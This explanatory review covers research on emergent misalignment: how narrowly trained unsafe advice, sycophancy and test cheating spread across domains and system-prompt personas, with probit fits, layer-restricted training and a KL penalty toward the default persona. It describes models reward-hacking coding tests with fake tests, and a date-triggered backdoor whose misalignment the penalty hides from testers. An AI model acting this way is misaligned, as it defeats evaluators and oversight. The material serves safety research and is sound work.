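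A plot of one rate against the other tends to bend, because neither can go below 0 or above 100 percent. The probit transform removes these limits. Take a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Φ(z) be the share of the curve that lies below z. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the value of z for which Φ(z) = p. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1, and 97.7 percent becomes 2. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the transformed rates lie close to a straight line with intercept α and slope β:

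Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

In an invented example, let α = −0.5 and β = 0.5. If 84 percent of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the prediction for home repair is

−0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0

which is the probit of 50 percent. If training continues until about 98 percent of the medical answers are unsafe, the prediction becomes

−0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

or 69 percent. The last 14 points of learning in the training domain add 19 points outside it.

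Rates of exactly 0 or 100 percent have no finite probit, so for k responses out of n, the researchers use (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) instead of k/n. A model with no unsafe answers to 256 medical questions is assigned a rate of 0.19 percent, which has a probit of about −2.9.

The experiments used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two from the Qwen 2.5 family, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture from the others. For each pair of domains, the runs from all five models lay close to a single line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 for all ten pairs with unsafe advice and all four with sycophancy learned from legal questions.

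Changing the usual training settings, such as the learning rate, the length of training and weight decay (which keeps the weights small), moved a model along the line without changing the line much. In Qwen 2.5 14B, neither changing the weight decay nor training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model altered the slope by more than 0.13. A developer who uses these settings to limit the spread of a behavior will therefore mostly get a model that has learned less of the behavior.

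### How well does the line predict?

The wide range of training settings makes a high R² easier to get here. The learning rates covered a millionfold range, and the weakest settings would hardly change a model. Both measured rates could therefore range from almost zero to very high, and any two quantities that rise together over such a range will be strongly correlated.

Predicting the behavior of a new model is a harder test. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth model's rates outside the training domain. The median R² fell to 0.67 for unsafe behavior but was 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe behavior, the line did worse than simply predicting the fifth model's own average for every run. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviors. Predictions this accurate can show that a model needs more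 testing, but they can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 10 percent.

OLMo 3 7B produced some of the largest exceptions. When the researchers trained it on extreme sports and tested it on medicine, its slope was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. As OLMo learned more unsafe behavior in extreme sports, its unsafe behavior in medicine therefore increased much less than the other models' did.

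The line also has to be fitted separately for each pair of domains, using models whose behavior in both is already known. It can predict how a new model will behave in a domain where other models have been tested, but not how any model will behave in an untested domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to predicting behavior in untested domains. The researchers found that a model's internal states on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward.

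Predicted rates depend heavily on the judge's criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues scored about 547,000 responses using both their own criteria and those of Betley and colleagues. They found 25.4 percent unsafe under their own criteria and 4.3 percent misaligned under the other set. The straight-line pattern held under both, with similar slopes, but a line fitted using one set of criteria can't predict the rates under another.

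The difference between the judges also affects what the line describes, because Mukherjee and colleagues' criteria for medical advice count an answer as unsafe if it leaves out a necessary caution. A model that had only learned to drop warnings would therefore seem to have become unsafe in general. The test domains also all involve giving advice, so the line describes how one fault carries over from subject to subject, but doesn't explain how training on insecure code leads a model to praise Nazis.

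Newer models may also react less to narrow training. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, and the two newest had the smallest average increases in misbehavior. On the scale described above, the averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, so its result may not mean that the model is robust. Gemma 4 31B, the other new model, averaged 0.079, but its increase for deception was 0.425.

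### Training only some of the layers

Choosing which layers to train did change the line. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, the slope was generally shallower when they trained later layers. From medicine to home repair, it was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 combinations of model and domain pair.

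A shallower slope means less spread only once the model has learned the behavior well. Suppose both lines have an intercept of −0.5, a value invented for this example. If the rate in the training domain is about 98 percent, the slope of 0.63 for early layers predicts a rate of 78 percent outside it, and the slope of 0.37 for late layers predicts 59 percent. If the rate in the training domain is only 16 percent, the predictions are 13 percent for early layers and 19 percent for late ones, so the shallower slope now predicts more spread.

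The researchers therefore also compared runs that had learned the behavior equally well, to within two percentage points. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate of unsafe answers in other domains by a median of only 2 points. Among the 376 comparisons where at least half the answers in the training domain were unsafe, the median reduction was 28 points.

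The models were about as sycophantic in other domains as in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained. A developer therefore can't assume that training late layers will keep every behavior within the training domain.

For unsafe advice, nobody knows why training early layers spreads the behavior more. One possibility is that some layers hold the features that produce broad behavior, but the explanation isn't simply that unsafe behavior is easiest to produce in the early layers. When the researchers added an "unsafe" direction to the model's internal states instead of training it, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

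Training later layers may also limit spread that a developer wants. Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern on a reading test. When the researchers trained later layers, what the model learned from one set of passages carried over less to other kinds of text and other languages. If refusal works the same way, a model whose safety training was confined to the last layers could fail to refuse harmful requests in some unfamiliar situations.

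### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how trained behavior spreads between contexts, which they define by the system prompt. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behavior when it plays other roles. If so, training in a context close to the default should change the shared persona and spread widely, while training in a distant context should mainly change the role played there.

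The researchers trained four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning more briefly about math, confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, and cheating on coding tests. The goblin behavior comes from a real case at OpenAI, where a habit rewarded under a "nerdy" persona appeared in other conversations. They taught each behavior separately under 15 system prompts in two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", a description of a homunculus made by alchemists, and a string of random text.

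To measure how closely a behavior stayed with its training prompt s, they defined its narrowness as

Δ(s) = B(s) − the average of B(s′) over the other prompts s′

where B is the rate of the behavior under a given prompt. If a model mentions goblins in 60 percent of responses under its training prompt and 10 percent under the others, the narrowness is 50 points. If the rates are 60 and 55 percent, it is 5 points, and the behavior has spread almost completely. Low narrowness can also mean that the model hardly learned the behavior, as with rates of 5 and 0 percent, so the formula is useful only alongside the rates themselves.

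The researchers measured each prompt's distance from the default persona before training. They placed the prompt before 10,000 web texts and averaged the model's internal states at the final input token to get a vector μ(s) for each layer. The distance is

d(s) = the average over the middle layers of 1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))

where μ(default) is the vector without any added system prompt. Greater distance went with greater narrowness. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. (The paper's abstract calls this a correlation with similarity, but the analysis uses distance.) Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can rank training contexts by how narrowly a behavior will stay within them, but can't say exactly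 how far it will spread.

They also looked for the two kinds of persona inside the trained models. They replaced a trained model's internal states with the original model's, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the same in every context. Replacing the states at the system prompt removed more of the effect than replacing them at the shared tokens when the behavior had stayed narrow, and the reverse was true when it had spread.

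### Widening and confining the spread

Zhao and colleagues tested whether moving a context closer to the default persona makes behavior spread further, since a correlation doesn't show this. In a first stage of training, they gave Qwen3-4B a prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor and trained it to respond to web text as it normally would with no system prompt. They then taught the model each behavior under the mentor prompt. They repeated the experiment with other personas as the first-stage target and added a control involving two unrelated prompts.

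| First stage | Distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor matched to an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor matched to a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
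| Two unrelated prompts matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the mentor to the default persona made all three behaviors spread more, especially sycophancy and cheating. But distance doesn't fully explain the spread. Of the four matched versions for goblins, the competitor version had the greatest distance but the second-lowest narrowness. In the last row, narrowness for sycophancy fell 9 points even though the distance hardly changed, so some of the effect comes from extra training of any kind.

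Earlier training on a different behavior can also make a behavior spread more widely. The researchers first taught Qwen to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under other prompts. With the earlier training, the narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Developers usually train models in several stages, so a harmless early stage could affect how widely a behavior taught later spreads.

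To confine a behavior, Zhao and colleagues penalized changes to the default persona. Training then minimizes

L = L_task + the average over x of KL(f₀(· | default, x) ‖ f(· | default, x))

where L_task is the ordinary loss under the training prompt, f₀ is the original model and f is the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two models give every response to x the same probability, and grows as they move apart. The model is free to learn the behavior under the training prompt but has to stay close to its old self when there is no system prompt. The table shows how often models showed a behavior learned under "You are a helpful assistant", which normally spreads widely.

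| Model and behavior | Training prompt, without → with penalty | Other prompts, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% → 61.0% | 39.4% → 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | 69.0% → 74.2% | 69.5% → 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, goblins | 60.1% → 64.0% | 50.5% → 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cheating | 87.9% → 86.7% | 87.1% → 24.5% |

The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but it also protected the model's behavior under many other prompts. This is the strongest evidence that the default persona influences the model's other personas.

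In reinforcement learning, a similar penalty prevented the unwanted behavior instead of confining it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a scoring system that the model could fool by writing its own fake test. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42 to 55 percent of responses, depending on the system prompt, even when the prompt forbade it. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2 percent of responses under every prompt, including the training prompt, and kept most of its gains in accuracy. They suggest that the penalized model rarely found the cheat, so training had little chance to reward it.

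Confining a bad behavior can also hide it. The same researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice with a fixed trigger in the system prompt, such as a particular date. When the trigger was absent, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 28 to 49 percent of the time without the penalty and 2 to 5 percent with it. But the model trained with the penalty was still misaligned about 60 percent of the time when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably think the model was safe.

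Some common remedies for emergent misalignment only partly remove it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on two of them, mixing other data into the training set and training on harmless examples afterward. With either remedy, models showed no misalignment on general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training context. A developer who uses such a remedy should also test the model on prompts like the original bad examples.

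### No test yet on refusal or care

The main limit of this research is that the experiments trained models to be unsafe, sycophantic or odd in some incidental way. Nobody appears to have published a test of either the probit line or the narrowness correlation on trained refusal or on care for people in distress. The closest result on care comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues, who found that training for beneficial traits in health conversations improved behavior on other subjects, but they didn't vary the training enough to fit a line.

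Zhao and colleagues did run one small experiment on removing refusal. They trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to answer "accept" to harmful requests, which raised acceptance from 0 to 100 percent. When a system prompt told the trained model to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26 percent of them. When a prompt told the original model to accept everything, it still refused about a quarter of the harmful requests. Both results fit the idea that refusal is part of the default persona. But the answers were single words, and the researchers used only one training context, so they couldn't test how spread varies with distance.

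If the Persona Hierarchy Model applies to refusal, developers should teach refusal with no system prompt or a very ordinary one, so that it carries over to as many contexts as possible. Refusals taught only under a specialized role, such as a medical assistant, might not carry over when a customer gives the model a different role.

Refusal probably spreads differently from unsafe advice. Unsafe advice is wrong in every domain, so a single line for each pair of domains can describe its spread. Refusal would need two lines, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, like the separate distance curves described earlier.

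A simple test would start with a helpful-only model. Researchers could train copies of it at many different learning rates to refuse harassment requests, then plot the copies' refusals of weapons requests against their refusals of new harassment requests. They could make a second plot for harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the two lines had different slopes, the developer could choose how much to train by weighing the extra protection against the extra false refusals. If the lines were the same, more training would only make the model more cautious about everything, and the developer would have to change the examples or the layers instead.
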